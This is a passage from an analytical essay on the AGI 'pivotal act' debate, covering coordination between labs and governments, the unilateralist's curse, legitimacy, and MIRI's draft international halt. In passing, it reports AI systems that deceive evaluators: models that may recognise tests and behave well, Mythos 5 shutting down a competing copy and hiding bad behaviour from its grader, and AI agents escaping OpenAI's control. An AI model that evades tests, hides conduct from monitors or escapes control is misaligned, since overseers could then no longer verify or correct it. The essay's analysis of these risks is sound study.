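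Another commenter suggested treating political and technical ability as substitutes, so that having less of one means needing more of the other. Someone who could build a perfectly aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political help, and someone who already ruled the world would need no AI. Every realistic plan lies between these extremes. Critch liked this idea. It implies that a laboratory with some government support could make do with a weaker AI, which would be easier to align.

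Support may depend on preparing before a crisis. The same commenter said that a shock doesn't make politicians smarter but can change their priorities. Somebody who had met everyone at the FDA, set up vaccine factories and designed emergency trials before COVID-19 would have found it much easier to get rapid approval. Similarly, an alarming accident might persuade leaders to halt large training runs if a laboratory and a government have already worked out how to do it, but might only start an argument if they haven't.

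A pivotal act could also have a government behind it from the start. In a later online debate, one participant pointed out that pivotal acts need not be unilateral. An international moratorium that held would count as one, and limited AIs could help enforce it through better computer security and control of chips. Their opponent doubted that even a single American security agency could agree internally to launch such an act with superhuman tools. If it did, the act would surprise almost everyone else with power, and the loss of trust could cause more danger than the delay was worth.

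A pivotal act backed by only one government could still start a war. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, examine the case for an American race to superintelligence and accept its assumption that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. If so, they argue, nuclear powers such as China and Russia would see the project as a threat to their survival and might attack its data centres or chip factories before it was finished, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike that they hoped would not lead to all-out war. The United States could avoid this danger only if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, did not know about the project, or believed they could win the race themselves. A declared plan to use AGI to shut down every other project would give them an even clearer reason to attack.

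Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust problem. Each would prefer mutual restraint to a race, and would race only if it expected its rival to, so reliable ways to check compliance could prevent the race. Joint support from the United States and China therefore matters most. But if those two agreed to stop everyone else and accept the same limits themselves, they could regulate most of the world's AI chips through ordinary law. An AGI might help with the remaining chips, but it would be enforcing an agreement that people had already made.

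One commenter on Critch's post proposed a compromise: build a safe AGI, try to persuade governments to act, and keep the option of acting alone as a back-up. Another called this reasonable but noted that the result would depend on when the team gave up on governments. If the team expected rivals to catch up soon, it might give up almost at once. The AGI's help with persuasion might also range from ordinary lobbying to running the government from behind the scenes. Rivals who knew about the back-up plan would still have the same reasons for fear.

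### What each side has to show

Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that an unaligned AGI could kill everyone, that another project will probably build one if the world allows it, and that no single actor with a weak AI could prevent this. They disagree about the coordination premise.

To conclude that a laboratory must act alone, Yudkowsky has to show that no group of institutions capable of stopping the laboratory's rivals will agree to do so in time, even if laboratories supply evidence and practical help. He also has to show that the laboratory could succeed against governments that could not be persuaded to help it. If he wants laboratories to plan for the act now, he has to show that the benefit outweighs the extra hostility and recklessness that the plan would cause. The failure to ban gain-of-function research supports only the first of these claims.

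Critch's argument needs at least one process that could reach a pivotal outcome before somebody builds an unaligned AGI. His posts give good reasons to prefer such a process if one exists, but the AI immune system doesn't show that one exists. A commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* said that the advantages of a process in the abstract are moot without a good concrete example. An agreement between the United States and China to control advanced chips is a better candidate because it would rely on an existing supply chain and existing inspection methods, but neither government has agreed to it.

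Yudkowsky estimates that the first groups with an AGI have at most two years to act, and a new law could take most of that time to pass and take effect. A laboratory that waited until it had an AGI before approaching governments would probably find that they could not act in time and conclude that it had to act alone. Critch's route requires laboratories to start much earlier, while their AIs are impressive enough to worry outsiders but not yet powerful enough to stop anyone.

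## Could the first laboratory be trusted to judge and act?

A laboratory that decides it must act alone has judged itself free of the inadequacy it sees in the world's governments. But its staff come from the same society, its managers answer to investors, and it is competing in the race that makes restraint so difficult. If bad incentives make governments fail, they should make laboratories fail too. This is the symmetry objection, and anyone who wants a laboratory to perform a pivotal act must answer it.

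### Why would a laboratory do better?

The best answer is that a pivotal act needs only one good team, while an agreement needs nearly every powerful country to behave well. A laboratory may also be easier to reform than a government. In a September 2021 chat with anonymous invitees, Yudkowsky worried that a frightened public would want a government to run the AGI project. He thought a government-run project would be "much more hopeless" than DeepMind.

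But the good team also has to be among the first to build AGI, and a race favours speed. Suppose two of ten laboratories are good enough. If all ten are equally likely to finish first, the chance that a good one does is 20%. If caution makes each good laboratory half as likely to win as a careless one, the chance falls to 11%.

Yudkowsky did not assume that the existing laboratories were good enough. Yudkowsky (2022), in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, set out what he would want from one. He wrote the essay in 2017, and MIRI published it almost unedited shortly before *AGI Ruin*. The six dimensions are:

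- **Trustworthy command:** the people in charge deserve trust and really do control the project.
- **Research closure:** the project can keep its discoveries to itself.
- **Operational security:** spies and thieves cannot get at its work.
- **Commitment to the common good:** it aims to benefit everyone, not just its owners or its country.
- **Alignment mindset:** its researchers put alignment first and look hard for ways their own designs could fail.
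- **Resources:** it has the money, computers and staff that the job requires.

MIRI also wanted such a project to have a big enough lead to spend a lot of time on safety. In 2017 it believed that no project met all its conditions, though it could see how one might. In 2021 Yudkowsky told the invitees that he had a few ideas to test, but that nobody seemed able to run a sizeable secret project full of trustworthy people. He might have worked with five particular people at Anthropic if they were isolated from their colleagues, but it seemed to him that he couldn't work with them without involving the rest of the company.

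So the symmetry objection doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who agreed that the laboratories were inadequate and counted this among his reasons for pessimism. It is a much bigger problem for anyone who uses his argument to defend an actual company's plans.

The record since then is mixed, even for Anthropic, which has a reputation for caution. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes an exchange from October 2026 between the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin complained that Anthropic was spending heavily to speed up AI research and had dropped its promise to slow down or stop, whatever its rivals did, if it could not show the risk was acceptable. Amodei replied that the company needed flexibility, and that its costly safety decisions far outweighed Calvin's complaints. He also said a responsible company has much more influence on the industry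 if it is at the frontier.

That may be true, but a company stuck in a bad equilibrium would say the same thing. The dropped promise was in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling more dangerous models. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out that Anthropic can change the new version whenever it likes, so outsiders have to trust the company. Zvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* reports that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October and said that AI companies weren't being nearly careful enough.

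The best evidence on the other side is Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in essentially all the world's important software. Anthropic could have exploited those flaws or sold access to everyone. Instead, it gave the model to security firms first so that they could repair the software. Zvi remarks in *Claude Mythos* that people rarely refuse power on that scale. Amodei says Anthropic had models of this class in February and held back general release until June, which probably used up much of its lead of several months.

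That was real restraint. But breaking into other people's computers would have been a crime, and a pivotal act requires a team to use its power when the law forbids it. The episode is therefore better evidence that a laboratory can hold back than that it would know when to act.

### The unilateralist's curse

A team with the best intentions might still act when it shouldn't. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe what happens when any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step that affects everyone. In one of their examples, twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one thinks the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead. The average temperature drops by almost a degree. Because the most optimistic actor decides for everyone, such steps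 happen too often, even if nobody is selfish or has biased judgement.

The arithmetic is the same as for several careless developers. If each of five teams independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a pivotal act safe, the chance that at least one mistakenly goes ahead is 41%. With ten teams it is 65%.

Bostrom and colleagues use a slightly richer model, in which each actor sees the true value of the step plus a random error and acts if the result is positive. Suppose the step is harmful, and its true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero. A single actor would take it 16% of the time, but with four actors the chance that at least one takes it is about 50%.

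A pivotal act is still subject to the unilateralist's curse, even though a first team that acts would stop the others before they get to choose. If the first team to build AGI declines, the second faces the same choice, and then the third. According to the catch-up premise, there will be several such teams within a few years, so the premise makes a mistaken pivotal act more likely as well as making one look necessary.

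As with careless developers, extra teams add less danger if they tend to be right or wrong together, as they might if they all relied on the same safety tests. But then a second opinion from another team is also less useful.

The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse, and the reverse case favours Yudkowsky's argument. When a step needs everyone's consent, the most pessimistic judge can block it, as any permanent member of the UN Security Council can with a veto. If a halt to AGI needs five governments to agree, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing, a good agreement has a 41% chance of failing.

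Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies:

- **Talk.** The actors share their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides.
- **Demand more evidence.** Each actor asks what it would mean to be the only one in favour, and sets a higher bar. In a model where the step's true value and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1 and average zero, the best bar is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four.
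- **Defer.** Each actor keeps its own opinion but obeys the law, a majority vote or its best guess at how a vote would go. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias towards acting.

American microbiologists managed something like this in 1974. They stopped their research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. In February 1975, scientists at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines.

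The microbiologists could wait, but a team that expects a rival to kill everyone within months may have no time for a conference, and consulting its rivals would warn them. Demanding more evidence remains the most workable safeguard, because a team can raise its own standard at once without telling anybody. A quick, confidential vote among a few leading laboratories might also be possible.

The curse would hardly matter if waiting were certain to be fatal, because an act with any chance of success would then be better than none. But teams have to judge whether that is certain, and they will disagree. The team most likely to act is the one with the most faith in its own AGI and the least faith in everybody else's restraint, and it could be wrong about both.

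One of the paper's historical examples is Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction. At first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues and set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, believing that he had overestimated the German threat. His fear was reasonable, but it led him to help start a project he came to regret.

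Another problem with voting, which Bostrom and colleagues note, is that a vote among everyone able to act leaves out people who could have gained that ability but thought doing so was a bad idea. For a pivotal act, these would include researchers who refused to build AGI, and they may be the most cautious judges available.

The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act without permission, citing the paper's admission that the historical record may support them. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse doesn't affect every kind of actor, and an actor who corrects for it does much better. But history is a poor guide here because the world survived all the past failures.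 Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, and their descendants destroyed huge areas of farmland, whereas a team that wrongly trusts its AGI would kill everyone.

### Could a team know that its AGI was aligned?

How often teams would make this mistake depends on how well they can check an AGI before using it. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), one of the most detailed assessments of this kind for existing models, Anthropic argues that its models probably don't have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely. It bases the last claim on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, and tests of the models themselves.

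Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing.

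A team planning a pivotal act could not argue that its AGI is safe because its abilities are limited. An AGI able to stop every rival is dangerous if it is misaligned, so the team would have to rely on the argument that it is aligned, the part of the case that Jurkovic and colleagues found inadequate.

More tests may not help much. Suppose a team begins with even odds that its AGI is aligned, that an aligned AGI passes every test, and that a deceptive one passes each test half the time. If the results are independent, ten passes reduce the chance of deception to less than one in a thousand. But suppose instead that half of deceptive AGIs recognise every test and behave well, while the other half always fail. Then the team learns no more from ten passes than from one, and there is still a one-in-three chance that the AGI is deceptive. Anthropic lists two problems of this kind among the limits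 of its report: its models may notice tests more often than it believes, and their behaviour may change suddenly as they grow.

According to a Japanese news report, ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」*, Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August. In one controlled experiment, several copies of its model Mythos 5 competed for resources, and one shut down a competitor. The model also hid bad behaviour from the system grading it.

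In 2017, MIRI set a much stricter standard than passing tests. It wanted developers to be able to explain what all the important computation in an AGI was doing, and to state and check every assumption behind their case for its safety. Anthropic accepts that evals, which are tests of a model's abilities or behaviour, can mislead. Its researchers wrote, "A safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it," in a passage that Ryan quotes in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

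A team would only need to know that its attempt made survival more likely, even if it could not rule out misalignment. To know this, it would have to estimate the odds honestly with and without the act, and it has strong reasons to overrate its own work. Anthropic told Congress that incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later backed away from this explanation, and Amodei admitted to Calvin that the company could have handled it better.

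Outside reviewers are the obvious remedy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, drew on far more private data than the October review. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold meant to give early warning. A team would want to hear about that kind of disagreement before it acted, but outside review would be hard to arrange for a secret project with only a few months to spare.

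### Would a state let it act?

In an online discussion in 2021, one participant told Yudkowsky that the nearest government would arrest the team and confiscate its AGI as soon as the GPUs melted, then use the AGI for other purposes. Yudkowsky replied that an AGI able to find and melt every GPU could probably melt other things too, or credibly threaten to. But he didn't see how a team could realistically get that far. He thought no owner or local government of a big laboratory at the time would knowingly go along with a deliberate pivotal act. The most likely exception he could imagine was Demis Hassabis forming an isolated team at DeepMind or making an emergency pact with Singapore.

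Yudkowsky's critic doubted that Singapore could resist the major powers after helping to destroy so much of other people's property. The critic also worried that researchers might solve alignment by some miracle and still fail because nobody had worked on the politics. Yudkowsky accepted that the politics was also an unsolved problem, though he thought it looked far less impossible than alignment.

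His answer about melting other things works only after the AGI is running. Before that, the team is a group of people in an office, and the police can walk in. His answer would also require the team to hold off governments by threatening them, which makes the team hard to distinguish from a new military power.

A dispute in 2026 shows how a government may respond when a laboratory limits what its AI will do. Anthropic did not want the Pentagon to use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. In February President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared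 that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing military functions. The judges didn't doubt the company's "noble intentions", but said the law was concerned with its actions rather than its motives.

A court in California had already found a parallel designation unlawful, and Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case. The government opposed the request in November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

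The government removed Claude from the Pentagon's systems and barred contractors from using it in their work for the department, even though the company had only refused certain uses of its product. It seized nothing, and other agencies could still buy Claude. A laboratory planning to destroy other companies' chips would give a government much stronger grounds to step in, even if the laboratory's intentions were good.

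This evidence counts against a lone pivotal act, but it also weakens Yudkowsky's case that governments cannot restrain AI. A government that can punish a laboratory for restricting its AI too much could also punish one for restricting it too little. In this case, however, the government used its power to demand fewer limits, so if it seized an AGI project, it might only put the AGI under less careful control.

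### What could make it legitimate?

Even if a team could get away with a pivotal act, it would be coercing billions of people who never agreed to it. The usual justification for using force without consent is self-defence. People may use force against an attacker if the threat is imminent, nothing milder would work and their response is proportionate. A developer about to run an unaligned AGI threatens everyone, even without meaning any harm, and hasn't asked for anyone's consent either.

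That comparison suits one reckless developer much better than it suits the owners of every AI chip. A hospital that uses AI to read scans threatens nobody. Destroying its chips is more like pulling down a house to stop a fire from spreading, which people sometimes accept in an emergency. But firefighters stop when the fire is out, and a court can decide afterwards whether they were right. A ban on AGI might have to last for decades, and no court could overrule a team with the only AGI in the world.

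The team would also be risking the lives of the people it meant to defend. Someone who was sure that everyone would otherwise die might accept a 20% risk that the AGI was unaligned. Many people are not sure, and a secret act gives them no say. Bostrom and colleagues consider a case in which two of the three actors able to take a step approve of it, but almost all of the millions it would affect oppose it. They think it might be morally better to let the millions vote.

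In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, MIRI's Nate Soares (2022) tries to limit what the team would decide. He agrees that a healthy worldwide collaboration would be better, but thinks that without one the job falls to whoever can prevent the catastrophe. He says it is morally imperative that this small group not decide directly how the future goes. It should end the danger from AGI, make no lasting decisions under pressure, and then hand the future to a process that leaves room for moral progress. To show why, he asks readers to imagine that the Romans had fixed their morals in place 2,000 years ago.

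Soares is fairly confident that a successful team would give up control. He argues that solving alignment takes unusual competence and sanity, and he expects people with those qualities to see why they should do so. He adds that all the serious alignment researchers he knows of are trying to avoid deciding the future themselves. But skill at a technical problem is weak evidence about how someone will behave with unlimited power, and the people who run a project may not be its alignment researchers.

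A commenter objected that no procedure for handing over the future is neutral, because somebody has to choose whose values count and how to combine them, and that choice also influences the outcome. A defender of the post replied that people would probably agree on much more if they had time to reflect, especially on serious matters such as slavery, and that the universe has room for many ways of life. The commenter is right that the team could not avoid influencing the outcome. But people who write a constitution influence a country far less than a dictator does, so Soares's distinction is still worth making.

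The larger gap in Soares's proposal concerns the time before the handover. The team would have to decide which computers to destroy, how to deal with governments that resist, and when the danger had passed. Critch notes in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that such a team needs people willing to violate property law and national borders. Soares asks these people to give up their power on a date they choose, when nobody can make them do it.

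Laboratories now publish rules for their models that conflict with using those models to carry out a pivotal act. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, from January 2026, forbids the model to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate power, even if Anthropic asks. Its tests for legitimacy are whether people gain power through fair processes, remain subject to checks such as courts and elections, and act openly. A secret plan to destroy the world's AI chips would fail all three tests. OpenAI's Model Spec states that humanity should be in control of how people use AI, and rules out using OpenAI's models to create cyber, biological or nuclear weapons.

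A laboratory could change its rules or train a special model without them, and Anthropic's constitution covers only the company's mainline models. But the rules point to a problem with requiring only minimal alignment. A minimally aligned AGI would serve a would-be dictator as well as it would serve a team trying to save the world. An AGI that refused illegitimate orders would protect people from its makers, but it might also refuse to perform the pivotal act. If that refusal was wrong, its makers could overrule it only if they had kept the power to remove the protection.

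## Why do the argument's authors now ask for an international halt?

Since 2023 Yudkowsky and MIRI have asked governments to stop everyone from building AGI, including the most careful laboratories. They no longer expect anybody to have an aligned AGI in time to perform a pivotal act. In 2021 Yudkowsky thought a worldwide halt was unachievable and a shorter delay nearly pointless.

### From "What's that delay for?" to "Shut it all down"

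In September 2021, Yudkowsky asked "What's that delay for?" and complained that slowing AI through public fear had no "visualized victorious endgame". He also worried that if somebody got lucky and discovered how to align an AGI, the public might be too frightened to let any project use the discovery. An invitee replied that this might happen, but not with a probability near 100%.

In spring 2022 he was still calling Critch's proposal for an emergency shutdown "obviously impossible in real life". In March 2023 he demanded something more drastic in a Time magazine article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, which responded to an open letter asking for a six-month pause. He wanted an indefinite worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, under an international agreement "with actual teeth", as MIRI (2024) put it in a strategy update the following January.

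In that update, MIRI made an international halt its main objective and ranked its own research below policy and public communication. If governments would not agree to a halt yet, it wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to later shut down a dangerous project or the whole field. By December, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments acted together to suspend the most advanced research.

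Yudkowsky and Soares took the case to a wide audience in September 2025 with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its central claim, quoted in The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn*, is that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. The claim applies even if a well-meaning team builds it first, so a laboratory can't use the book to justify building AGI before its rivals do.

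MIRI published a draft agreement two months later and has kept campaigning. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) mentions an op-ed in The Hill that asked the US government to lead a global halt. In September, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien noted in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026) that the escape of AI agents from OpenAI's control over the summer had turned out to be much worse than the company's first announcements implied. In October, MIRI updated a memo of official Chinese statements, which it reads as showing that China has been willing to discuss global AI governance since at least 2017, though that is far from agreeing to a halt.

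### Which premise moved?

Yudkowsky and his colleagues may have changed their position because they lost hope of having an aligned AGI to act with, came to think governments were easier to persuade, or came to think chips were easier to control.

MIRI gives the first two as its reasons. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* says it had become "increasingly pessimistic" about solving alignment in time and "more hopeful (relatively speaking)" about agreements between governments. The January update says the same at greater length. By MIRI's own account, its main research programme since 2017 had largely failed, and GPT-4 was more impressive than some MIRI staff had expected. Some of them concluded that building an AGI that could destroy the world might take few or no new ideas.

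Meanwhile, the public and policymakers took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's article was the most visited page on Time's website for a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. At a US Senate forum, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, began by asking everyone present how likely they thought doomsday was. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, attended and wrote that MIRI would not have predicted this at the start of the year.

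MIRI does not mention chips among its reasons. Yudkowsky had conceded in October 2021 that the narrow supply chain might make chips easier to control than he had thought, and the draft agreement depends on that supply chain. But this shows only that a halt looked more practical to him than before, and no one says in these statements that it changed anyone's strategy.

MIRI's doubts about international coordination have changed less than its campaign for a halt might suggest. In 2024 it still thought its policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but it considered every other plan it knew of even less likely to work. For example, someone who gives a 1% chance to an aligned AGI arriving in time and a 3% chance to a halt should work for the halt, even though they still think governments will almost certainly fail.

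The new strategy therefore depends on having lost hope in alignment. A defender of MIRI's strategy admitted that they would be much less keen on government intervention if they expected a solution in time. Some people dispute this pessimism. One commenter on the update thought researchers might solve alignment within ten years, and estimated that only ten or twenty people had ever tried an original approach, many of them sharing the same assumptions. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein showed that they didn't need it, so a field can look stuck until shortly before it succeeds.

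Lisa Thiergart, who helped with the update, dissented for a different reason. She thought persuading laboratories and building a scientific consensus was more promising than hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. Her forecast has held up on regulation, since no government had imposed anything like a halt by the end of 2026.

### Could they have asked sooner?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had long argued against MIRI's plans, finds it remarkable that nearly everyone in AI safety spent about twenty years trying to build a safe superintelligence and hardly anyone proposed coordinating a pause. On this view, much of the case for a pause was already available in 2021. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the person who raised the idea with Yudkowsky in September 2021 was anonymous, and said the earliest public arguments for slowing down they could find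 were from April and December 2022.

When asked what people could have done before there was a race to stop, Dai suggested admitting that alignment research might fail, studying politics, warning prominent AI researchers earlier and building institutions that could support a pause. Dai also thought people should not have talked about using their own AI to change the world without wide consent, because such talk made the idea seem normal and spread it. Critch similarly complained that merely intending a pivotal act does harm.

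Defenders gave several reasons for the delay. Many people assumed that computing power was not a bottleneck, in which case a ban would have required far more intrusive policing. Many also expected AI to leap to superintelligence without years of chatbots to alert the public. Publicity might also have attracted more people to the race, and one defender cited the founding of OpenAI as an example. Another argued that a campaign for a pause makes sense only once there is a race to oppose. Dai's side answered that Christiano and a growing number of other researchers did not share the first two assumptions, yet they did not campaign for a pause either.

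The defence is weakest for the period after October 2021. By then Yudkowsky had accepted that chips might be controllable, and he had already guessed that AGI might come before self-driving cars. He still lacked a receptive public, but he could not know how receptive it was without asking. When he did ask, the response surprised him. But ChatGPT came out in November 2022, between the private chat and the article in Time, and it may have changed more minds than any argument did. An earlier campaign would have reached fewer people, though it might have left governments better prepared when they started listening.

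### How the draft agreement would work

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) from MIRI's technical governance team detail how states could enforce a halt. They mainly want to prevent superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, but they want development to stop before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research.

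The United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country. At first they would be the only members of its executive council, which could act only if both agreed. A technical body would run the system day to day, and either country could veto its decisions.

The first limit is on training, measured by the total number of arithmetic operations:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
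| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Above 10²³, to modify a model that already exists | Banned |

The ban would begin at about a twentieth of the computing used to train GPT-4. The limit is low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, and because better methods keep getting more out of the same computing. Companies could keep running their existing models, and the technical body could make exceptions for safe uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

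The second limit is on chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and place it in a declared building open to inspectors. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. This limit would help enforce the first. An undeclared cluster of 16 H100s, running at half its top speed, could train a small model of 10²² operations in about a week, but would need two years to reach the 10²⁴ operations of a banned one.

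Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared building. This is feasible because the supply chain is narrow. AI chips depend on TSMC and ASML, and the special memory they use comes mainly from two or three companies. Factories that nobody could monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Countries outside the agreement would normally be unable to buy the chips or the equipment to make them, which would give them a reason to join.

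Inspectors would also check what the chips are doing. They could use cameras, measure electricity use, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. Training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running one does, so connecting the chips with slow cables would prevent training while still allowing models to run. Owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not check.

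The third limit, on research, is the most controversial. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, so controls on chips alone would eventually have to cover home computers. They would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to monitor through interviews, auditors and employment records. Whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum abroad.

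A country that broke the rules, or refused to join and tried to build a superintelligence, would first face diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, any member could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the chips or, as a last resort, use military force against the hardware. That member would have to explain its action publicly, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat had ended. The other members would promise not to retaliate. A country could leave the agreement after a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment.

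Scher and colleagues openly answer the questions Yudkowsky put to Critch about who would control a worldwide shutdown system and what violence it would use. Their answers also show how much the halt would depend on its two leaders.

### Would the draft hold?

The council can order an inspection of a suspicious site, and the country concerned must let inspectors in within 24 hours. But the council acts only by consensus, so either the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its spies and on the threat of force against a nuclear power. Scher and colleagues cite Iraq and Iran as precedents for force, but those countries were much weaker. The draft looks strong enough to restrain a small state, but it would restrain the United States and China only as long as both wanted it to.

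Hidden chips are another difficulty. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find a site with 100,000 H100s and probably one with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000. At the speeds they assume, a secret cluster of 1,000 would reach the banned level in 12 days and match GPT-4's training in under eight months. This would not be fatal with today's methods, because GPT-4 was far from an AGI. It could be fatal if secret research made training much more efficient, so the ban on research has to work about as well as the controls on chips.

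The draft may also be going out of date. In November 2025 Scher and colleagues believed it would be "technically sufficient" if governments adopted it at once. But they warned that if companies trained AIs that could substantially automate AI research, inspectors would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would be more invasive and perhaps impossible. AI has since begun to speed up research at Anthropic, so a halt signed now would probably need some of the controls the draft was meant to avoid.

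Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for a halt does not exist yet. They suggest starting with a joint declaration, hotlines and an exchange of information about data centres, then adding limits as trust grows. This gradual approach is sensible, but arms-control agreements often take years, and Scher and colleagues warn that a halt gets harder to enforce the longer governments wait.

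### A pivotal act without an AGI?

If nobody will have an aligned AGI in time, nobody can perform the pivotal act that the original argument calls for. It could still be true that only an aligned AGI could save us if governments cannot stop AGI and no weaker measure works. But a successful halt would refute the premise that governments cannot coordinate to stop AGI, so anyone who campaigns for one must think that premise might be false.

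A halt might itself be a pivotal act. In a later online debate, one participant said MIRI was still working on a pivotal act, now an international ban, possibly followed by a programme to raise human intelligence. Another remembered that MIRI's staff used to insist on an aligned AGI and rejected weaker suggestions, such as using AI to earn billions of dollars.

The closest comparison on Arbital's list is a borderline case, a world government with strong monitoring. The draft provides for similar monitoring but leaves countries independent and free to withdraw, which makes it a weaker candidate for a pivotal act. But the definition depends on the effect, not on who acts or what tools they use. A halt would plainly make a large difference to the long-term future if it lasted until people could build AGI safely, but it would not qualify if it ended after five years and the same race resumed.

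If an international halt counts as a pivotal act, people could in principle perform one without AI. Yudkowsky used to take people's failure to do this as evidence that they couldn't, but he now asks them to do it.

Whether a halt is pivotal therefore depends on how it ends, the same issue he raised when he objected to delay in 2021. One critic of the draft complained that it has no exit plan, and a defender replied that it creates a body with the power to change the rules. Scher and colleagues do suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a field of alignment research with years of successes, broad agreement that its methods work, and a single cautious project under worldwide monitoring. They expect this to take perhaps decades, and think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

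According to MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares both think people should not attempt to align a superintelligence at their present level of ability. They would rather make people more intelligent first, for example by running human minds as software, and leave alignment to those smarter people. MIRI notes that regulators could recognise success more easily this way than if they had to judge whether an AI was safe. The plan also gives the delay a purpose. Arbital had long listed a sufficiently large increase in human intelligence as a potential pivotal act.

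But this exit would be slow, because even if parents could have much more intelligent children, the children would need about twenty years to grow up and learn the subject. If the ban on research cut the yearly gain in efficiency from threefold to 20%, the computing needed for an AGI would still fall nearly 40-fold in that time, so the limits on chips would have to become much stricter.

Copying minds into software might be quicker, but it is also dangerous. Arbital's examples of existential catastrophes include a brain scan so detailed that it reveals how the brain's algorithms work and quickly leads to an unaligned AI modelled on them. Scher and colleagues would let the coalition restrict brain mapping and brain-inspired AI if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. The coalition might then have to ban some of the research that Yudkowsky and Soares are counting on to end the halt.
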